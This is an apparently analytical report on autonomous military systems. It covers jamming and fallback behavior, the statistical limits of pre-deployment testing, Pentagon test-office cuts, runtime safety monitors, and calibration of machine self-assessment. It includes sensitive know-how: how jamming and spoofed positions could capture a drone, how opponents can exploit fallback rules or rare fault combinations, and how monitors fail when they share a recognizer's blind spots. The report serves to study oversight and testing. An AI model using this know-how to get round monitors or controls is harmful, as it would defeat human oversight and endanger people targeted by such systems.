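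DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) describes early flights at China Lake, California, where teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew modified RQ-23 Tigershark drones. The trade publication GovConWire reported that both teams flew two real aircraft with four simulated ones and navigated without GPS. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software.

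The harder tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week series with up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. A human commander gave the aircraft objectives, then the test scenarios denied them communications and GPS for extended periods. They had to find and engage both planned targets and "pop-up" targets that appeared during the mission, while a simulated air defense system protected the targets. In a final demonstration in February 2019, six real aircraft and up to 14 simulated ones made four runs. DARPA reported that they carried out their objectives even without communications or GPS.

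Those announcements don't give the number of targets found and missed, or compare the results with those of the same aircraft flying without CODE. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, although the testers scaled the simulated threats to match.

The surprises were also limited in kind. An Air Force adviser said CODE used "play-based tactics", which sound much like a sports team's prepared plays, and that people could easily write new ones for each mission. A pop-up target appears at an unexpected time and place, but the software already has a category for it and a play to use against it. CODE is therefore good evidence that drones can do a familiar kind of job without a communications link, but weak evidence that they can handle a vehicle or tactic that was missing from their design. The program ended in 2019, and the Navy's aviation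 command took over the software.

### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides have flown huge numbers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by watching video from the drone's camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jamming caused some of these failures, but so did weather, faults and pilot error. At a failure rate of 70 percent, a unit needs to launch an average of 3.3 drones for each one that arrives.

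One response was to replace the radio with a cable. A fiber-optic drone unreels a hair-thin strand of glass behind it, which carries the video back and the commands out. Radio jammers have no effect on it, and it has no control signal for an opponent to locate. Russian units used such drones heavily in early 2025 against the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. The cable can snag or break, and the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives. But the pilot has a clear picture until impact and can notice if the target is a dummy. Guiding vehicles by wire is older than the war in Ukraine. In 2016 the Defense Science Board discussed Seafox, an underwater mine-disposal vehicle that its operator guides through a wire, and wanted future versions to keep the operator in control of the final step.

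The other response was to have software on the drone control the last part of the flight, keeping it locked on a target the pilot has chosen. This helps because jammers often sit near the target, and a diving drone may drop behind trees or hills that block its signal. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful strikes from 10-20 percent to about 70-80 percent, and that units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures do not come from a controlled trial, and units may have first tried the technology where they expected it to work best.

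Terminal guidance needs little judgment from the software. A person has already chosen the target, and at 100 kilometers an hour a drone covers the last 500 meters in 18 seconds. The tracker only has to keep the target in the center of the picture. But if a truck drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the tracker may follow the tractor, and a pilot who has lost the link can't correct it.

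Both responses left a person to choose the target. The war is strong evidence that links often fail and that some functions must therefore move on board. So far it is much weaker evidence that armies need machines that can interpret an unfamiliar scene on their own, since a cable or 18 seconds of tracking has solved part of the problem.

### When nobody receives the warning

In 2016 the Board wanted systems to compare their situation with their design limits and report any violation to their teammates, "human or machine". A drone that has lost its link cannot report to a human, so its self-assessment is useful only if it triggers a fallback, such as holding, returning or shutting down.

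In a hypothetical example, a drone's recognizer picks out 100 targets, of which 90 are real and 10 are mistakes. If the link works, the operator rejects eight of the mistakes and wrongly rejects two real targets, so the drone strikes 88 real targets and two mistaken ones. If the link fails, the drone can strike all 100 or break off whenever its self-assessment reports doubt. If it reports doubt about six of the mistakes and nine of the real targets, breaking off in those cases means it strikes 81 real targets and four mistaken ones.

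| Arrangement | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Strikes abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link works and the operator checks | 88 | 2 | 10 |
| Link lost, drone strikes everything | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Link lost, drone breaks off when in doubt | 81 | 4 | 15 |

Self-assessment cuts the wrong strikes from ten to four, which is still twice the number with an operator. It also makes the drone abandon nine good targets. An operator with a working link could have taken a second look after a needless warning, but a drone on its own loses the strike. Self-assessment therefore has to be more accurate to be worth having when the link is down, which makes the demand for a warning harder to meet.

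Another drone might take the operator's place, since a short-range link between nearby drones is often harder to jam than a long one to a ground station. A drone on the other side of the object may see that the supposed launcher is an empty frame. But if both drones carry the same recognizer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems.

Someone has to choose the fallback behavior before the mission. The simplest is to hold, which for an aircraft means circling until contact returns. This suits brief interruptions, such as when a hill blocks the signal. If a jammer stays on, circling burns fuel and makes the aircraft a predictable target for air defense gunners. A ground vehicle that stops may block the road for the convoy behind it.

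Holding also requires a time limit. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone that waits 10 seconds before reacting to a lost signal flies 280 meters without supervision, and one that waits a minute flies 1.7 kilometers. A short limit reduces that distance but lets an opponent trigger the fallback with brief jamming.

Returning to base saves the aircraft and whatever it has recorded. In 2012 the Board counted automatic return after lost communications among the proven capabilities that the services underused. In 2016 it warned that opponents could exploit such rules. The two positions are consistent, because automatic return is a good response to a broken radio, but an opponent with a jammer can use the rule to send drones home without shooting any down.

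The return flight needs navigation, and an opponent who jams the control link may well attack the GPS signal too. In December 2011 Iran displayed a captured US RQ-170 stealth drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that his side had jammed its communications to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran. US officials blamed a malfunction, and the engineer's account remains unconfirmed, but a drone that returns to base when it loses contact could plausibly be captured this way.

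A drone can also abort by landing, crashing or destroying itself. This prevents a wrong strike, though the wreck could still hit someone, and the military loses the drone. If the drone lands intact, the enemy may also get information from it. The Board pointed out in 2016 that an autonomous system would carry its commander's intent, its mission orders and details of its targets.

Continuing the mission is the only one of these behaviors that keeps the jammer from succeeding. It works well when the plan is still sound, as with a drone photographing a bridge. It is most dangerous when the situation no longer matches the plan, because the drone may repeat one mistake at every target until it runs out of fuel or weapons.

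Much of the trouble comes from using the lost link as the trigger for the fallback. A lost link is evidence about the radio, but only weak evidence about whether the drone can do its task. After losing contact, a drone over familiar terrain with clear pictures and consistent position readings may have good reason to continue, while one that sees objects unlike its training pictures has good reason to stop. Combining the two signals makes the fallback harder to exploit, since the opponent has to both jam the link and supply strange inputs. It also requires the drone to estimate its own competence well enough to choose between acting, asking and stopping.

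### Better links or cheaper machines

Some of this difficulty disappears if the link survives. In 2016 the Board recommended spending heavily on links: $400 million over five years for prototypes that would share radio frequencies automatically, and $180 million over three years for software to manage frequencies across a whole theater of war. Its experiment with ten or more self-reliant drones would have cost $40 million. The spectrum projects also called for autonomy, because the frequencies would have to change faster than people could plan them. But a mistake in choosing a frequency can usually be reversed, unlike a mistake in choosing a target.

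Another response to jamming is to use cheap drones and accept the losses. If a $500 drone reaches its target 30 percent of the time, each arrival costs about $1,670. A drone with on-board guidance that arrives 75 percent of the time is a better buy only if it costs less than $1,250. Above that price, an army could reasonably keep buying the simple one. The simple drone also has little need for a careful fallback, since a $500 drone crashing in a field is a small loss.

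This calculation treats each failure as independent, which gives five such drones an 83 percent chance of getting at least one through. But if one jammer covering the target defeats all five, sending five is no better than sending one. A low price also does not reduce the harm a wrong strike does to the people it hits.

Cheap drones and cables also suit short distances better than long ones. The Board's minefield plan needed an undersea vehicle, possibly close to 100 feet long, to carry the torpedoes from a distant shore. Nobody would treat such a vehicle as expendable or run a cable to it across an ocean. A better transmitter would not help much either, because the vehicle would have to stay quiet to remain hidden.

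## Why testing before deployment is not enough

A vehicle that crosses an ocean out of contact gets no help on the way, so its crew needs to know in advance how it will behave. The Pentagon learns this through test and evaluation, its formal process for establishing what a system does before and after the services field it. First, in developmental testing, engineers from the contractor and the program office check the system against a written specification, which might require a recognizer to identify 90 percent of tanks at two kilometers. Then, in operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions meant to resemble combat, and testers judge whether it helps them carry out a mission. This can reveal problems that a specification misses, such as a radio that works on a workbench but is too hard for soldiers to operate in gloves.

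Testing before deployment suits machines whose behavior changes smoothly. An engine that runs well at 0 and at 40 degrees Celsius will almost certainly run at 20, so a few tests cover a wide range. Passing tests gives much less assurance about how learned software will behave in the many conditions between those tested. The software may also change after testing, and an enemy may confront it with a situation the testers did not include.

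### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its trials, and the trials are independent, meaning that one result does not affect the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence rule out every value of p that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives

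p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 820 years |

A system that fails once or more in every 1,000 trials on average would complete 2,995 trials without a failure at most one time in 20. This does not mean that a system with such a record has a 95 percent chance of being good. If one failure occurs, about 4,700 trials are needed for the same confidence.

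Testing a $500 drone on 3,000 one-way flights costs $1.5 million, which an army can afford. Firing a $1 million missile 3,000 times costs $3 billion, so testers fire only a few and learn little about how often the missile fails. Ten firings without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent.

Testers can also easily overstate how independent their trials are. Three thousand pictures from 30 flights are not 3,000 independent trials, because the pictures from one flight share the same light, weather and ground. If those conditions decide whether a recognizer fails, the test amounts to about 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent.

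### Nearly ten million combinations

Testing before deployment can limit the estimated failure rate only for the conditions that the testers sampled. If a recognizer passes 3,000 trials in dry country without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than about once in 1,000 trials there. But if a tenth of its missions take place in snow, where it fails 20 percent of the time, its overall failure rate is about 2.1 percent, even if it fails only once in 1,000 trials elsewhere. That is about 21 times the limit estimated from the tests.

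Testing a system in every combination of conditions can quickly become impractical. Ten factors, such as light, weather, terrain, distance, viewing angle and camouflage, with five levels each, produce 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. A simulator that took one minute per combination would need more than 18 years to try each one once.

Testers don't have to try every combination to estimate an average failure rate, just as a pollster doesn't have to ask every voter. If they draw 3,000 trials at random from the mix of conditions the system will meet in use, the 3/n bound holds for the average failure rate however many combinations exist. Many faults also need only two or three conditions to coincide, as with snow and netting, and random trials will find those easily. In the next table, each of the 9,765,625 combinations is assumed to be equally likely, and the system is assumed to fail always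 when the listed number of factors are at particular levels.

| Factors that must coincide | Share of combinations affected | Expected failures in 3,000 trials | Chance that testers see none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 percent | 120 | practically zero |
| 3 | 0.8 percent | 24 | practically zero |
| 4 | 0.16 percent | 4.8 | 0.8 percent |
| 5 | 0.032 percent | about 1 | 38 percent |
| 6 | 0.0064 percent | 0.2 | 83 percent |

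A fault that needs five factors to coincide has more than a one-in-three chance of going undetected in the test. If those factors coincided only by chance, the fault would appear about once in 3,000 uses and would hardly matter, but an opponent who discovers it can create those conditions every time.

Testers can do better than random draws by planning which combinations to try, a method called design of experiments. A few dozen well-chosen trials can cover every pair of levels among the ten factors. But each trial covers only 120 of the 15,000 three-way combinations, so 40 trials cover at most a third of them.

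### Software that changes after its test

A test result applies only to the version tested. If a vendor retrains a recognizer every month, and testers must show from scratch that each version's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need 36,000 trials without a failure each year. Project Maven's vendors were under pressure to deliver new versions overnight.

Retesting a recognizer that stays fixed between updates is mainly a matter of time and resources. Developers can store thousands of labeled pictures and run each new version on them in minutes. The pictures lose some of their value with reuse, because developers tend to keep whichever version scores best on them. They also don't show any camouflage the enemy has adopted since they were taken.

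Software that learns while it operates is harder to test. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2016 that the Pentagon's methods were inadequate for such software, and that no amount of testing could be exhaustive because the software's behavior depends on what it has encountered and in what order. Ten experiences can occur in 3,628,800 different orders. Two drones that leave the factory with identical software may therefore behave differently after a month at the front, and a test of one would be imperfect evidence about the other. Ilachinski concluded in his 2017 study that such a system needs periodic retesting and recertification, at intervals that depend on its history, and that existing practice did not provide for this.

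### Conditions nobody listed

More computing power helps testers work through a long list of conditions, but it can't add conditions missing from the list. If the ten-factor test's camouflage levels had been bare, netting, foliage, mud and snow, it would have missed the Russian trucks with zebra stripes.

Statisticians can estimate the chance of meeting a condition missing from their data by counting the conditions that appear exactly once. I. J. Good published this method in 1953, following an idea of Alan Turing's. If 3,000 pictures from the field include 60 conditions that appear only once, the chance that the next picture shows a new condition is about 60 in 3,000, or 2 percent. Testers could use this estimate to decide whether a system's data covers a region well enough for the system to work there. However, the estimate assumes that the next picture comes from the same source as the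 others. It will hold reasonably well for terrain and weather, but it will fail when the enemy repaints its equipment.

### What the Board recommended

In 2012 the Defense Science Board observed that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before the services fielded it. Urgent needs in Iraq and Afghanistan had pushed prototypes into use. The early record therefore does not show that operational testing failed. The Board also noted that troops used the machines in ways their designers hadn't planned, often with great benefit, and that autonomous systems tend to be brittle in new uses. The traditional response was to add staff, so people handled the surprises.

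Safety rules on test ranges required unmanned systems to follow a scripted path. If a system left that path, range staff often aborted the test, in many cases destroying or damaging the vehicle. This could happen even when the system had found a better route. The Board wanted testers to judge whether a system achieved its mission, and to build models that predict its decisions and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

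The Board's 2016 report made three recommendations about testing. Recommendation 3 asked the Pentagon's operational and developmental test offices to create a new approach for software that learns and adapts, drawing on commercial practice. The Board suggested starting with logistics, because an expert can quickly judge whether a supply plan is good. Developers would release the core software early, test it between releases, and return to the previous version whenever users found the new behavior unacceptable.

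In Recommendation 4, the Board called for testing throughout a system's life, with standards for continuous checking and data sets that grow with live test results. It also asked testers to include the jamming and cyberattacks they expected from adversaries. In Recommendation 5, it asked the Pentagon's acquisition chief to require a simulation strategy for the same lifespan, because some programs built models for the design stage and then failed to update them. The Board's method was to run thousands of simulated cases, then check the simulator against live trials at the extremes.

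Simulation greatly reduces the cost of trials, since a computer can run 3,000 of them overnight. But the 3/n bound then describes failures in the simulator, and it applies to the battlefield only as far as the simulator resembles it. Simulations, like red teams, also include only the conditions that somebody has thought of. Continuous testing does better here because it adds conditions that troops have actually met, but it can add them only after troops have met them.

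A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reached a similar conclusion in 2023 after examining how the Air Force tests AI. It urged the service to test AI continuously and to put a senior official in charge of testing. In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Soon afterward, the office itself changed, and its guidance changed again.

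### The test office and its cuts

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defense gun failed its tests, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office to the defense secretary (2026). The services run their own tests, while DOT&E sets policy, oversees the tests of major programs and reports independently to the secretary and to Congress. DOT&E has listed DARPA's SAIL-ON program among research projects.

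On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end contractor support within seven days. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered rapid fielding. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

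The size of the cut to the Pentagon's testing office depends on whether one counts staff or authorized posts. According to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 94 staff before a new ceiling of 46 cut it by about half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted authorized civilian posts, which fell 76 percent, from 126 to 30. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (2026).

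The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. The office had about 2.1 programs for each post before the cuts and 3.8 afterward, a rough measure because some posts are administrative. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Staff pointed in particular to gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the Pentagon's fast-track route for fielding prototypes. GAO described a risk of undocumented faults reaching troops but did not identify a case in which that had happened.

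Hegseth defended the wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit for learning systems. Early use exposes software to conditions that no tester would have invented, and the Board wanted software in users' hands early. But early use helps only if someone collects the failures, works out their causes and gets them fixed. When the contractor support ended, the office's staff lost access to its central store of test data for about two months.

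The office's plans since then partly follow the Board's advice. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible" and calls for simulation that testers continually check against physical trials. The office intends to overhaul its test policy and manuals, build diagnostics into software, and use data from every stage of a system's life. It also plans to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, which the Board criticized in 2016. Merging the stages could speed up the testing of each new version, but it also makes it harder to keep the people who judge a system apart from the people who want it to pass. An independent office half its former size is less able to keep them apart.

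Other reforms have moved slowly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared Pentagon test policy with the practice of leading companies and made 13 recommendations. Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) lists the four practices that the policies did not fully reflect: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital replicas of a system, and gathering user feedback throughout. GAO recorded that the Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Senator Warren's office wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of the 13.

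By July 31, 2026, the office's annual reports had disappeared from its public website. A defense official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries might use AI tools to compile profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible because the reports describe weaknesses, but they were unclassified and many had been public for years. POGO, a government watchdog, has archived them. The defense act for fiscal 2026 had already required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The office was still analyzing its workload that June, and in August two members of Congress demanded that the department reverse the cuts and restore the reports.

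### Checking the system while it runs

If tests before deployment can't cover every condition, some checking has to happen during use. Runtime monitoring means checking a system's inputs, state or outputs while it operates. The Board described two arrangements in 2016. In one, a robot runs each incoming command through an onboard simulator and carries it out only if the predicted result obeys a set of rules. This can also catch malicious commands. In the other, engineers add a second processor beside the one in control, as the Navy did with its Aegis combat system. The second processor records inputs and decisions, and it lets a crew watch what a new function would do before the function controls anything.

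A stricter design gives the monitor something to switch to. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s under the name Simplex, and DARPA later funded research on designs of this kind. Here is how it could keep a drone inside a permitted area while a complex learned program flies it:

1. Engineers write the rule in terms of things the drone can measure, here its distance from the boundary and its speed.
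2. They build a simple controller that does nothing but brake and hover, and verify mathematically from which distances and speeds it can stop in time.
3. Several times a second, the learned program proposes a command.
4. The monitor calculates where the drone would be at the next check if it obeyed, and whether the simple controller could still stop it from there.
5. If so, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over.
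6. The learned program gets control back once the drone has regained a safe margin.

Suppose the drone flies at 30 meters a second and can brake at 3 meters per second squared. It needs 30² / (2 × 3), or 150 meters, to stop. With ten checks a second, it covers 3 meters between checks, and its position may be off by 10 meters, so the engineers set the switch at 163 meters from the boundary. The drone will then stop before the boundary whatever the learned program does, even if nobody has seen it do that before. For this one rule, the engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, not the millions of possible behaviors of the learned program.

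The Air Force uses a similar design in its F-16 fighters, with the pilot in place of the learned program. Since 2014 it has fitted them with software that compares the predicted flight path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software rolls it level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

### Testing the monitor

The guarantee depends on the figures used to calculate it. If a tailwind reduces the drone's braking to 2 meters per second squared, it needs 225 meters to stop, so switching 163 meters from the boundary leaves it about 60 meters outside. The engineers can allow for strong wind by making the switch happen farther from the boundary, but then the drone can use less of its area on calm days. They can't allow for something that affects braking if nobody thought of it, such as a kind of ice the drone has never flown through. A spoofed satellite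 position would be worse, because the monitor and the learned program would both rely on it.

Still, few things could break this monitor. Most involve braking, position or speed, which engineers can measure. This approach is harder to apply to a recognizer, because nobody can write "this is a tank" as a rule about distances and speeds, and no simple verified recognizer exists that could take over when the complex one has problems. A monitor can check that the camera works, that the picture is sharp and that the drone is inside the area where it may strike. But it also has to estimate whether the recognizer is right, and that estimate usually comes from learned software too.

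Adding a monitor to catch a recognizer's failures does not reduce the testing needed if testers wait for failures to occur naturally. Suppose a recognizer fails in 1 of every 100 cases and the monitor catches 90 percent of the failures. Only 1 case in 1,000 is then an uncaught failure. Showing that rate without a monitor takes 3,000 trials without a failure. To show that the monitor misses less than 10 percent of failures, testers need it to catch about 30 in a row. At one failure per 100 cases, collecting 30 failures also takes about 3,000 trials.

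Testers can save time by causing failures on purpose. They can show the recognizer netted tanks, inflatable launchers and striped trucks until it has made 30 mistakes, which might take an afternoon. But those are the mistakes the testers knew how to cause. A monitor that catches all 30 may still miss a mistake caused by a disguise that is new to both the monitor and the recognizer. If the two learned from similar pictures, they are quite likely to fail together.

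The limits of testing therefore support the Pentagon's two demands to different degrees. They are a strong reason to set runtime limits that engineers can state and verify, and to keep testing after fielding. They are a good reason to want a machine that warns of its own limits, provided someone has measured how often it warns when it should. They are a weak reason to want a machine that adapts to surprise, because its test record goes out of date when its behavior changes in the field. A force that wanted both adaptation and warnings would have to retest the system and its monitor after every substantial adaptation.

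## How a machine estimates its own competence and acts on the estimate

A requirement that a machine report when a task exceeds its competence must be put into numbers before testers can check it. A mine-hunting vehicle, an unmanned undersea craft that searches the seabed with sonar, is a useful example because it is often out of contact and its mistakes can sink ships. The Navy was already using an autonomous vehicle to find mines in 2016, according to the Defense Science Board.

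### Health, inputs and expected success

The vehicle can monitor whether its own parts work. Low battery voltage or a weak sonar pulse indicates a fault on any seabed. It can also measure how closely its sonar pictures resemble those in its training set. And it can estimate its chance of success, such as the probability that a lane that ships will use is free of mines.

These signals can conflict. A vehicle in perfect health may cross a coral bed unlike anything in its training set. On a familiar seabed covered in mine-sized rocks, its health and inputs look normal, but its chance of success is low. An unfamiliar seabed that is flat and empty may be easy to search.

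The Board wanted self-assessment to cover both a machine's internal health and the conditions around it. In its description of CAML, DARPA was more interested in the chance of success, and listed a system's "likelihood to succeed under specific conditions" among the things that learning systems could not communicate.

The defense contractor BAE Systems built software called MindfuL for CAML. According to Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust*, MindfuL groups features of past sensor data into topics such as "dark", "rain" and "shiny", and records how well the learning system performed under each. It then compares the current scene with these records to produce a competency score. It also calculates relative entropy, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and alerts the operator if the scene differs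 significantly from past ones.

A damaged sensor can also trigger that alert, because its pictures no longer resemble the training data. BAE presents this as a way to find faulty sensors. But the operator would need a separate health check to know whether to repair the camera or distrust the recognizer. The article gives no figures for how often the alerts are right.

### Calibration

The usual measure of confidence calibration, the match between stated probability and actual accuracy, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

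ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, a_b the share of those that are right, and c_b their average confidence. Suppose the vehicle labels 200 objects on the seabed.

| Stated confidence | Objects | Labeled correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 100 | 91 | 4 points |
| 80 percent | 60 | 48 | 0 points |
| 60 percent | 40 | 20 | 10 points |

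The ECE is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10, or 4 percentage points, which researchers write as 0.04.

The vehicle in the example labels 159 of 200 objects correctly. If it reported 79.5 percent confidence for every object, its ECE would be zero, a perfect score, but its confidence scores would not show which 41 labels were wrong. ECE also depends on how many bins the testers choose.

The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The vehicle in the table scores 0.142. If it reported 79.5 percent every time, it would score 0.163.

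### Novelty detection

Testers can measure three kinds of failure in a novelty detector. Missed novelty is the share of unfamiliar cases that raise no alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar cases that raise one, and delay is the time between meeting something unfamiliar and raising the alarm.

Reducing a detector's false alarms, delays or missed detections usually makes at least one of the other two worse. Suppose a vehicle takes one sonar picture a second, and its detector raises an alarm on 50 percent of unfamiliar pictures and 1 percent of familiar ones. The detector will flag a strange seabed after two pictures on average, but it will also raise 36 false alarms an hour. If the designers require three alarms in a row, false alarms drop to about one in 280 hours, but the average delay grows to 14 seconds. A vehicle moving at 2 meters a second travels 28 meters in that time.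 The stricter rule also misses 75 percent of unfamiliar patches that take only five seconds to cross, while the original rule misses 3 percent.

These figures assume that each picture is an independent chance to raise the alarm. But successive sonar pictures look alike, so if the detector misses a seabed once, it will probably miss it again, and it may also repeat a false alarm.

### Selective prediction

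In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes the other cases to a person or another sensor. Testers measure both the share of cases the system handles itself, called coverage, and its error rate on those cases. Neither number means much alone, since a system can get a very low error rate by answering almost nothing.

The two recognizers each identify 60 of 100 netted vehicles correctly. One reports low confidence on 35 of its 40 mistakes. If it also reports low confidence on 10 of its correct answers, and declines every low-confidence case, it handles 55 vehicles and gets five wrong, an error rate of 9 percent. The other reports 95 percent confidence in every answer, so any confidence cutoff would have it handle either all 100 vehicles, with an error rate of 40 percent, or none.

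Selective prediction requires only that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, so it can work even if all the confidence percentages are too high. But a machine that has to weigh the harm of a mistake against the benefit of success also needs the percentages to be accurate.

### When a mine-hunting vehicle should ask

Suppose the vehicle has just searched a lane for mines. If it declares the lane clear, it gains 10 points if that is right and loses 100 if a mine remains. It can instead ask an operator who is always right, which deducts 1 point. The vehicle then gains 9 points overall if the operator confirms the lane is clear, and loses 1 point if the lane is mined. If it holds, leaving the lane undeclared, it scores zero.

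If p is the probability that the lane is clear, the average results are

declare = 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

ask = 10p − 1

hold = 0

The vehicle should hold when p is below 10 percent, ask when p is between 10 and 99 percent, and declare when p is above 99 percent. If the link fails, it can only declare or hold, and it should declare when p is above 100/110, or about 91 percent.

| Chance that the lane is clear | Declare | Ask | Hold | Best with a link | Best without a link |
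|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −94.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Hold | Hold |
| 60 percent | −34 | +5 | 0 | Ask | Hold |
| 95 percent | +4.5 | +8.5 | 0 | Ask | Declare |
| 99.5 percent | +9.45 | +8.95 | 0 | Declare | Declare |

Suppose the vehicle reports 95 percent when the true figure is 60 percent. Without a link, it declares the lane clear, expecting to gain an average of 4.5 points, but loses an average of 34. With a link, the mistake does little harm because asking is the best choice at both 60 and 95 percent. The vehicle gains an average of 5 points instead of the 8.5 it expected.

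Without a link, a vehicle that reports 95 percent confidence can be overconfident by only about four percentage points before declaring becomes a losing choice, and the 95 percent bin in the calibration table had a gap of four. Underconfidence does much less harm. If the vehicle reports 85 percent when the true figure is 95, it holds and gives up an expected 4.5 points.

The example assumes that the harm of losing a ship and the benefit of an open lane can be measured on one scale, and that only the average result matters. A navy that could not accept losing even one ship would want a higher threshold. The example also assumes that holding loses no points. If a convoy is waiting and holding loses 5 points, the threshold for declaring without a link falls from 91 to 86 percent. Operators also make mistakes. If the operator approves one mined lane in 20, asking is better than holding only when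 p is above 40 percent, instead of 10. Most importantly, the rule treats p as the true probability, but the vehicle has only its estimate.

### Vision models in unfamiliar conditions

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how such estimates change when satellite images deteriorate. They took 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier on top of each without changing the encoder. On clean images, accuracy averaged 84 percent and the calibration error was around 4 points. They then added artificial clouds at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell to 34 percent at the third level and 15 percent at the fifth. At the fifth level, the calibration error ranged from 32 to 82 points depending on the encoder, and nearly all of it was overconfidence.

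Selective prediction also failed. Dropping the least confident 10 percent of answers raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank toward zero as the clouds thickened. Low accuracy is expected at the heaviest level, where clouds cover the whole image, but high confidence is a problem. A simple input check that measures cloud cover might catch it. The clouds were synthetic, and retraining the encoders might give different results.

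Not every vision model becomes badly overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was right 86.2 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 9.4 points because its confidence was too low. On ImageNet-V2, a somewhat different set of photographs, the newer models' calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

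The researchers' explanation is that an unfamiliar setting raises confidence relative to accuracy in both generations of models. The newer models start out underconfident, so the rise brings their confidence closer to their accuracy. The improvement therefore comes partly from two errors canceling. When the researchers corrected the underconfidence using familiar pictures, ConvNeXt's error on such pictures fell to 1.6 points. But the same correction increased the error of another new model, EVA, on heavily corrupted pictures, by 3.4 points at the most severe level. A developer who corrects underconfidence on familiar pictures can therefore remove caution that would have helped on unfamiliar ones.

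Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and found a similar trade-off under real changes, such as new hospital scanners and camera locations. Methods that improved calibration in the new setting often made it worse in the familiar one. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several models' outputs also helped. Averaging helped less in the satellite study, perhaps because the five classifiers in each group shared one encoder and so tended to make the same mistakes.

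Larger differences between training and use leave larger calibration errors. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors above 55 points for models trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches. Its method often reduced the error to below 15 points, still far more than the mine-hunting vehicle's margin of four.

A military buyer may not find calibration figures for the model on offer. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers presenting models for satellite and aerial imagery, and none reported a calibration measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers also often introduce new language models without measuring whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

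### Language models judging their own work

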